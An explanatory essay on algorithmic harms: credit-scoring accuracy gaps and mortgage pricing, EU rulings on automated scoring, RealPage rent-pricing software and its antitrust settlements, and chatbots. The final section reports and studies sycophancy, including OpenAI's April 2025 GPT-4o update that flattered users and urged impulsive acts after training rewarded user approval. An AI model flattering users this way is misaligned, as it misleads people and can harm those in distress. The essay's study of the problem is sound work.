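A credit file can be free of errors and still contain little information about a borrower. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the anonymised credit files of 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and social circumstances to test whether a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default equally well for everyone. They estimated the risk of applicants whom mortgage lenders had rejected by checking whether those people repaid other debts, such as car loans.

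The score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income applicants. Accuracy here means the chance that a person who will default has a worse score than a person who won't, and guessing would give 50%. If the score ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time for other applicants, an 8% reduction would lower that to 78%.

Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, gave the disadvantaged groups more weight, and tried machine-learning models with hundreds of variables. These changes hardly narrowed the gap, because the main problem was the data. Differences in credit files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and more past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

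In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, noisy credit scores can harm a group overall, even though they make some people look safer than they are and others riskier. A lender who knows that a score is unreliable gives it less weight, so a careful borrower with little credit history can't stand out from the average. Blattner and Nelson calculated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people it was already inefficient to reject. The problem can also perpetuate itself, because someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one.

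The difference in accuracy is well supported, since it comes from a very large set of real files. The effect on approvals is less certain because it depends on a simplified model that assumes bell curves and leaves out how lenders set prices. Making scores equally precise would require information that the bureaus currently lack. Adding rent payments, for example, would help tenants with thin files who had paid on time but hurt those who had paid late.

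More powerful models can also have uneven effects. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare default predictions from traditional and machine-learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average loan prices could also rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

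Suppose an older model gives 100 borrowers the same 3% risk of default. A newer model estimates the risk at 2% for 70 of them and about 5.3% for the other 30. The average is still 3%, but the 70 now get cheaper loans and the 30 pay more. If one ethnic group is overrepresented among the 30, it will pay more on average, even if the model has no information about race and every prediction is correct. The result comes from a simulation, so it does not show what lenders charged after adopting machine learning.

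### Different prices for the same risk

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied US mortgages on which a government agency or government-sponsored company covers losses from default. Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so that risk can't easily justify charging equally risky borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher interest, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The extra interest cost them an estimated $450 million or more a year.

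Economists measure such differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A 2019 draft by Bartlett and colleagues, which gave a higher yearly total, put the difference at 7.9 basis points for loans to buy a home and 3.6 for refinancing. The hypothetical example below uses 4 million borrowers who each owe $200,000.

| Extra interest rate | Extra cost per borrower each year | Total for 4 million borrowers each year |
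|---|---|---|
| 2 basis points (0.02%) | $40 | $160 million |
| 5 basis points (0.05%) | $100 | $400 million |
| 8 basis points (0.08%) | $160 | $640 million |

A difference of 5 basis points costs a borrower about $8 a month, and the borrower would have to compare many other people's loans to notice it. If the estimate is off by one basis point, the total changes by $80 million.

*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020), by two Federal Reserve economists, disputed that such gaps reveal discrimination. Borrowers can often accept a higher interest rate in return for lower upfront charges. On a $200,000 loan, for example, a borrower who takes a rate 5 basis points higher to save $500 upfront comes out ahead for the first five years. The paper used data on both rates and upfront charges for loans that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured in 2014 and 2015.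 Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates about 8 and 10 basis points higher than white borrowers. After adjusting for credit score, location, lender and week, the difference was only 2 to 3 basis points, and lower upfront charges offset it. Lenders offered every group the same choices between rates and upfront charges.

This is a serious objection to any study that looks only at interest rates. But Bhutta and Hizmo could not rule out that lenders had steered minority borrowers towards loans with higher rates. Lenders did earn slightly more from those borrowers, including about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers. Bhutta and Hizmo's data also covered only one type of mortgage.

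A later analysis from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, took upfront charges into account and still found that Black borrowers paid more than similar white borrowers. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports that they paid $1,583 more on a 30-year, $200,000 conventional loan, which has no government insurance, and $542 more on an FHA loan. Over 30 years, that is about $53 and $18 a year. The analysis could adjust only for risks that appear in the mortgage data, so other differences between borrowers may explain part of the gap.

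The researchers compared people with similar credit scores, so these gaps come from how lenders set prices, how borrowers choose loans, or risks that the data don't capture. The gaps are not direct evidence against credit scores, and a perfectly accurate score would not remove them.

### Comparison with human judgement

Despite its faults, credit scoring may still be better than what it replaced. In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve concluded that scoring had probably made credit more widely available. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) found that after a large American car-finance company adopted automated scoring, it became better at screening out high-risk borrowers and could offer larger loans to safer ones. This is good evidence that scoring helps lenders and reliable borrowers, but it comes from one company, and high-risk borrowers may have found it harder to get a loan.

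People also discriminate in ways that a score can't. Bhutta and Hizmo cite a 2016 study by Hanson and colleagues in which loan officers' response rates to emailed mortgage questions differed by the sender's race. They also cite Woodward and Hall, who found that mortgage brokers before the 2008 financial crisis typically earned more from Black and Hispanic borrowers, by nearly 1% of the loan amount. On a $200,000 loan, that is almost $2,000 upfront, far more than the gaps in the later data. Scoring doesn't explain all of the improvement, because new rules after the crisis stopped brokers from earning more by selling loans with higher rates.

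Fintech lenders rely on algorithms instead of face-to-face meetings. Bartlett and colleagues found that the racial gap at these lenders was smaller than at other lenders for FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The gap was about the same for mortgages that the government-sponsored companies had bought. Automation seems to have reduced discrimination in part of the market, but it did not eliminate it.

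### Scores outside lending

Landlords, insurers and employers also use credit data to judge people. Employers in the United States generally see a version of the credit report rather than the score, but an error in the report can still reach them. If a bureau adds a stranger's unpaid bill to a woman's file, she might pay $200 a year more for a car loan and $150 more for insurance, and then lose a flat to another applicant. Each company has made a small, cautious decision based on the information it had, but she bears all the losses, as in Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers.

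US law requires a company that turns someone down because of a credit report to tell the person, who can then get a free copy and dispute it. But the CFPB found that a debt could reappear in an Equifax file after a successful dispute, because the software usually blocked only records that matched the deleted one almost exactly. If the lender sold the debt to a collection company, the new owner's report could get through. When the consumer complained again, Equifax typically did not take the earlier deletion into account.

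Companies that buy old debts may know little about them. Mithal told the Senate about Asset Acceptance, which had bought tens of millions of accounts for pennies on the dollar. The FTC accused it of giving credit bureaus information that it knew, or had reason to believe, was inaccurate. The company agreed to a $2.5 million judgment, which also covered unlawful debt collection.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. Losing one phone contract is a minor harm, but if other companies use the same assessment, she could also be refused more important things. She can't correct the assessment unless she can find out how it works.

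### The EU's response

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit bureaus argued that this rule did not apply to them because lenders made the decisions. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the bureau. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used and how much each counted.

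A court in Wiesbaden saw that this left her without protection. SCHUFA did not have to explain the decision because the lender had made it, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give the score a determining role (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so a bureau needs to rely on one of the exceptions. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

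On the same day, the CJEU ruled on how long credit bureaus may keep insolvency records. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register keeps a record of the release for six months, but the bureaus' code of conduct let them keep it for three years. The CJEU held that a bureau may not keep the record longer than the public register does, because the release is meant to let people take part in economic life again.

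In February 2025, in the case of the woman refused the phone contract, the CJEU ruled on how much a company has to explain, a question the 2023 ruling had left open, as Mondaq notes. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" clearly enough for people to see which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must notify an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

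These rights are most useful to someone who knows that a score has harmed them. They could help a refused applicant discover a stranger's debt in her file. They are much less useful against a small overcharge that nobody notices, or against a model that is less accurate for people with thin credit files, because an explanation of one person's score can't reveal a pattern across millions of people.

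The AI Act instead places duties on credit-scoring systems before anyone complains. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the high-risk list includes AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Lawmakers postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The required testing could reveal differences in accuracy between groups that no individual borrower could detect, but it would not by itself supply the data missing from thin credit files.

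The AI Act's list of high-risk systems exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. Yet if such a system wrongly flags an applicant, they may be denied a loan, just as they might for a low credit score. As with content moderation, even a system that rarely flags honest people can produce many false positives if it screens enough of them. The GDPR may still give applicants who are wrongly flagged a right to an explanation, but the software that flagged them will not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring.

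## Rent-setting software

A tenant who pays too much because of pricing software gets no notice of it, unlike an applicant who is refused a loan. The rent looks normal, partly because other buildings nearby may use the same software.

The largest US supplier is RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. In 2023 landlords used them for about 4.2 million flats, or roughly 10% of rented homes in US metropolitan areas, according to Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). The share can be much higher locally. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham.

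This software was low-risk by default. The EU's AI Act doesn't govern American rents, and its high-risk list doesn't include rent-setting software. A program that recommends prices to companies also doesn't obviously threaten anyone's safety or rights.

### From private data to a daily price

The most detailed public description of the software comes from a complaint published in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint is the plaintiffs' account, and RealPage later settled without a trial. RealPage had three programs. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, relied on private data from competing landlords. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied mainly on information landlords entered themselves.

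Landlords who used YieldStar or its successor agreed to share details of every lease, including the rent after discounts, along with how many people visited and applied. RealPage updated these data nightly. It also had access to confidential data from customers of its other products, which brought the total to more than 16 million homes.

Every night, the software forecast vacancies and applications for each building. It used private leases from similar buildings nearby to calculate a range of market rents for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom flat. It never recommended a rent below that range, but it could recommend one above it. If flats were letting faster or slower than forecast, it recommended a new price. It could also recommend an increase when a building was on target but competitors' rents had gone up. It chose the size of a change by estimating how many tenants the building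 would gain or lose at each price.

RealPage made it easier to accept a rent recommendation than to reject it. A manager could accept all of a building's recommendations at once, but had to give a business reason for each rejection. A RealPage adviser who disagreed with a rejection could take the matter to the manager's supervisor. Landlords could also set the software to accept recommendations automatically, by default up to a change of 3% a day or 8% a week.

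Calder-Wang and Kim repeat an older report that managers accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations. But according to the complaint, landlords set 40% to 50% of prices for new leases within 1% of the recommendation from January 2017 to June 2023, and more than 85% within 5%. The 5% test is very loose, since on a rent of $1,750 it allows a difference of $87.50, which is more than either of the average overcharges that economists have estimated.

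### How rents can rise without an agreement between landlords

In this invented example, landlords A and B own similar buildings on the same street. Each lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month and keeps $1,300 per flat after running costs. If only one landlord raises the rent by $50, four tenants leave, and three of them move to the other building. If both raise it, each building loses only one tenant.

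| Who raises the rent | A's tenants | A's monthly profit | B's tenants | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | $130,000 | 100 | $130,000 |
| Only A | 96 | $129,600 | 103 | $133,900 |
| Both | 99 | $133,650 | 99 | $133,650 |

A landlord who raised the rent alone would lose $400. If both landlords raised it, both would earn more, but each could then gain another $250 by going back to $1,500 and attracting the other's tenants. To keep both rents high, they would normally need an agreement and a way to enforce it.

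Shared software could lead to the same result without an agreement between them:

1. A and B each sign a contract with the software company. They never speak to each other.
2. The software raises both rents by $50 at about the same time.
3. Each building loses one tenant instead of four, so the software concludes that tenants hardly react to higher rents.
4. It recommends another increase. The managers accept because their profits have risen and rejecting the recommendation takes effort.

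Errors of this kind can lead to coordinated prices without anyone intending it. Calder-Wang and Kim list them among several possible causes, along with programmers telling the software to maximise the landlords' joint profit. The researchers had no access to RealPage's code, so they could not tell which explanation, if any, was right.

The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a software company should recommend competitive prices, because landlords might not buy a product that set their rents too high. In the example, A would earn more by undercutting B. But if A compares its profit with what it earned before buying the software, it sees a gain of $3,650 a month and may be satisfied.

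According to the complaint, a RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The complaint also alleges that landlords exchanged information directly. For example, in September 2020 a director at the landlord Camden asked a counterpart at Greystar about rent increases on renewals, and learned how Greystar planned to set prices in the next quarter. If such exchanges raised rents, the software did not cause the whole increase.

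### Two estimates of the cost

Calder-Wang and Kim matched records of which management companies had adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession that began in 2008, buildings with the software cut rents and filled more flats than comparable buildings without it. During the recovery, buildings with the software charged more and had more empty flats. This suggests that the software helped landlords respond to the market, which sometimes benefited tenants.

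Other results point to coordination. Buildings with the software charged higher rents and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same program. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. They then tested whether the rents were better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit or by users of the same program maximising their joint profit.

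Each explanation implies different costs for the landlords, and if an explanation is correct, those costs should not change with factors that affect only demand. From 2009 to 2017, joint profit was the better explanation for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO, which another company owned until RealPage bought it in December 2017. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

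Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of an affected flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats, that comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though they give the yearly total as $1.5 billion. They assume that users of each program were still coordinating in 2019, although the clearest evidence of coordination ends in 2017.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a higher estimate in December 2024. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) puts the cost at about $70 a month per affected flat, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The method, set out in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), starts with two figures from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper.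 If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 4.79% of its tenants. If every building in the city does so, they lose only 1.93%. The Council assumed that the figure for users of one program lies on a straight line between the two. If 20% of a city's flats use the program, for example, the result is:

tenants lost = 4.79 − 0.20 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.22%

In the standard theory, the most profitable rent depends on this sensitivity and on the cost of supplying a flat:

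rent = cost × sensitivity ÷ (sensitivity − 1)

If coordinating landlords charge $1,750, the formula implies a cost of about $1,335. Landlords with the same cost who competed with one another would face a sensitivity of 4.79 and charge about $1,687, so the overcharge would be $63 a month. The $1,335 cost is calculated from the rent by assuming that landlords coordinate, and was not observed directly.

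| | Calder-Wang and Kim | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 2019 | 2023 |
| Extra rent per flat each month | about $25 | about $70 |
| Total per year | about $1.3 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Is there coordination? | Tested against competition | Assumed, citing Calder-Wang and Kim |
| How tenants respond to rents | Detailed model of ten cities | Same two figures for every city |

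The Council's total implies about 4.5 million flats, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's 4.2 million, so the two estimates differ almost entirely in the cost per flat. Rents were higher in 2023, but even an increase of a third since 2019 would raise Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 only to about $33. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two estimates model tenants' responses. Calder-Wang and Kim's model is more detailed, so their figure is the better guide to 2019, but it may be out of date.

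Both papers call their totals lower bounds because other landlords can raise their rents when their competitors do. The totals are lower bounds only if the software caused the coordination, since the Council acknowledges that the cost should not count against the software if landlords would have coordinated without it. Neither total subtracts the benefit to tenants of faster rent cuts in a recession.

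Economists are still debating the mechanism. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, note that pooling information can change prices even when every landlord acts independently. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, writing in PYMNTS, think fixed capacity can explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. If one landlord's building is full, tenants who leave another landlord's building can't move there, so the two landlords have little to gain from coordinating.

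### RealPage's reply

RealPage says landlords may follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. The acceptance figures in the complaint partly support this, since landlords set at least half of new prices more than 1% away from the recommendation. But a recommendation can influence a landlord who doesn't follow it exactly. In the Council-style example above, a landlord who rejects the recommended $1,750 and charges $1,720 still charges $33 more than the competitive rent.

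RealPage also says that its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to a competitor's rents. When the Council published its estimate, RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted the company, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

Scarce housing is another explanation for high rents, and the Council itself called it the root cause. A 4% overcharge can't account for most of what tenants pay, but a household that spends half its income on rent still loses 2% of its income to it.

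### What competition law achieved

A tenant is unlikely to discover an overcharge of $25 or $70. The tenant has no mistaken decision to appeal, and comparing rents with a neighbour doesn't help if both buildings use the software. Economists detected the loss only by comparing thousands of buildings over many years. Competition law suits this kind of harm because it protects the market as a whole, so no tenant has to show a severe loss.

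The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the case relied partly on each landlord's own agreement with RealPage to share private data and use the software to align prices.

RealPage agreed to settle the Justice Department's antitrust suit in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend a rent. RealPage can train its models on private data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. It must not obstruct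 landlords who want to reject a recommendation, and any limits on rent cuts must match the limits on increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

A critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing". The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The invented example gives the critics some support, because the software could misjudge A's tenants using only A's own records, which the settlement still lets it use.

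Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. The court applied the "rule of reason", which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against any benefits. Ordinary price-fixing, by contrast, is illegal without proof of its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court treated this case differently partly because the landlords did not communicate directly with each other and did not rely completely on the algorithm.

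In October 2026 the court gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover tenants of buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025 (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Divided among 4.2 million flats over those seven years, the money comes to about $1 per flat each month before legal fees, one twenty-fifth of the lower estimate of the overcharge. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the amount partly reflects each side's chances of losing at trial.

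The settlements also limit what states can recover. In July a judge ruled that the attorneys general of Washington, D.C., and four states could seek fines and court orders but not damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The states that joined the federal suit are still pursuing RealPage, and in September they asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal settlement had made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Nine of them have settled with Greystar and LivCor, another landlord, for $7 million each.

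San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have banned rent-pricing algorithms, according to the University of Florida. A ban could also prevent the faster rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found during the recession, depending on its wording. McQuade (2025) argues that existing competition law is inadequate, but that new laws should target only the critical features of schemes like RealPage's.

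Competition law would be harder to apply if each landlord used separate software. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competitors, but not in markets with only one station. If competing algorithms learn not to undercut each other, there may be no shared data or common contract that a prosecutor could call an agreement.

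## General-purpose chatbots

The AI Act puts chatbots in the limited-risk tier because of the danger that people might not realise they are talking to a machine. Since 2 August 2026, it has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The European Commission says the transparency rules should reduce deception and manipulation and help people make informed choices.

The worry that people would mistake a chatbot for a person was sensible in April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and a typical chatbot answered questions on a company's website. By 2026, ChatGPT had 1 billion users a week, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Few of them can believe that a person is typing the answers. The harms that researchers and litigants now link to chatbots mostly affect people who know they are talking to a machine. The Act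 places separate duties on the most capable models behind chatbots.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its maker, OpenAI. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is a rare published account of a company underestimating the risk of its own product.

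OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers and scoring them on several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the invented example below, a user with no savings asks about leaving a job to sell candles.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Score from main signal alone | Score with 60% main signal, 40% approval |
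|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risk | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

When user approval carries enough weight in training, training rewards flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's usual pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement in advance.

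OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It did not estimate how many people had acted on such advice, so the episode is much better evidence about OpenAI's tests than about how much harm occurred.

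Like Facebook before its 2018 change, OpenAI had mainly checked whether a sample of users responded well in the short run. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, as other safety risks already could. It also admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

### Users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentages of users who showed possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unusual attachment to ChatGPT. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people for 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used, and for the 1 billion of 2026. The 2026 numbers assume that the percentages have stayed the same.

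| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The same person can also be counted in many weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total.

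The estimates may also include many false positives, as OpenAI warned. Suppose that 400,000 of 800 million users, or 0.05%, discuss suicidal plans in a given week. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 320,000 people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly. The total would be 0.14% of users, close to OpenAI's figure, but about seven in ten of those flagged would be false positives. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates. The true number could also be higher than the estimate, since some people in danger never mention it to a chatbot.

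Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. Someone who is already suicidal may open ChatGPT because it is available at three in the morning. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare such people with similar people who had no access to a chatbot. The third row, on attachment to ChatGPT, is a partial exception because nobody can become attached to it without using it, but attachment is not always harmful.

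In a week, 1.2 million people who may be planning suicide use ChatGPT. If its replies made things worse for one in 1,000 of them, ChatGPT would harm 1,200 people that week. If its replies persuaded one in 100 to seek help they would not otherwise have sought, 12,000 people would benefit. Nobody has published measurements of either rate.

OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations. When the conversations involved psychosis, mania and similar problems, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025 met the company's guidelines only 27% of the time, while the October version met them 92% of the time. On suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77% to 91%. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, the earlier model failed less often than this in ordinary use. OpenAI's own software produced the scores, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found that it gave 39%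 to 52% fewer undesirable answers. At the same time, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, in effect raising its rating of these risks almost three years after launching ChatGPT.

### Flattery and users' judgement

The April update was an extreme case, but milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a test on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

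The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a less agreeable one. The flattering model endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. Its users rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment recorded people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. It also didn't compare the models with friends, who might have taken the users' side too.

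In another of the experiments, about 800 people read replies written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Flattery affected both groups about equally. This suggests that the AI Act's disclosure duty for limited-risk chatbots, which requires telling users that they are talking to a machine, gives them little protection against flattery.

Warning users that a chatbot may flatter them might protect some of them from delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated conversations between a flattering chatbot and a perfectly rational user. The chatbot kept supplying evidence for whatever the user already suspected, which could convince the user of something false. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them were misled much less often, but some still were. They easily detected constant flattery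 but had more trouble detecting occasional flattery. Because real users are not perfectly rational, the simulation shows how a delusion could grow but not how often this happens.

Chatbots can mislead people without stating anything false. Suppose someone trying to guess a rule for number sequences thinks it is "even numbers", when it is actually "any increasing numbers". If a chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, it is correct, but 3, 7, 20 would have revealed the mistake. In an experiment on discovering rules, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that people using a GPT model with its default behaviour grew more confident over three rounds. Randomly chosen examples, which could contradict a user's guess, were more helpful for finding the rule.

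The best evidence against these worries comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot while a control group did not. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who had started on opposite sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery pushed people towards extremes, they should have ended up further apart, as most of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted.

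A more flattering version of the chatbot reduced this convergence, but the information in its answers outweighed the effect of the flattery. The results may differ because of the kind of question. A chatbot can add facts about investments that the user didn't know, but in a quarrel it gets only one side's account. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared using the chatbot with using no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of AI. Chatbots could therefore improve many decisions on average and still make people more stubborn in personal conflicts.

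The two teams also disagree about whether companies profit from flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted and preferred the flattering model. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that users like a moderate amount of flattery, and commercial models already provide it.

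### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes one of the first long trials of chatbots' social effects, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than freely chosen ones.

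In the trial's best-known result, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot and that the season could explain the change.

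*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached. The study altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions made people 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. People also found these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Four weeks of conversations had no detectable benefit for mental or social health compared with a single conversation.

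That decline in appeal also shows a weakness in the tests OpenAI relied on in April 2025. A company that asks users for their reactions after one or a few conversations will overestimate how much they will like a friendly model a month later and miss the attachment they form in the meantime.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became about 0.10 SD less lonely and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. The group's general well-being, mood and working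 time did not change detectably.

The effect on loneliness is about as large as the effects researchers have found when people quit social media. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the teenage depression example, it would move about 160,000 of 10 million regular users below the threshold for the loneliest 10%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary use of chatbots has a social cost, but it comes from one experiment with modest statistical confidence (p = 0.03). Expectations may also explain part of the effect, as in the experiments with quitting social media. The difference in loneliness was larger two weeks after the experiment (0.16 SD), but only 66% of the other group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group. If the people who dropped out of the two groups differed, the comparison could be misleading. Zhao and colleagues also found no sign that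 people who spent more time with AI each day benefited more from the break, which is a reason for caution about the link with heavy use in the OpenAI trial.

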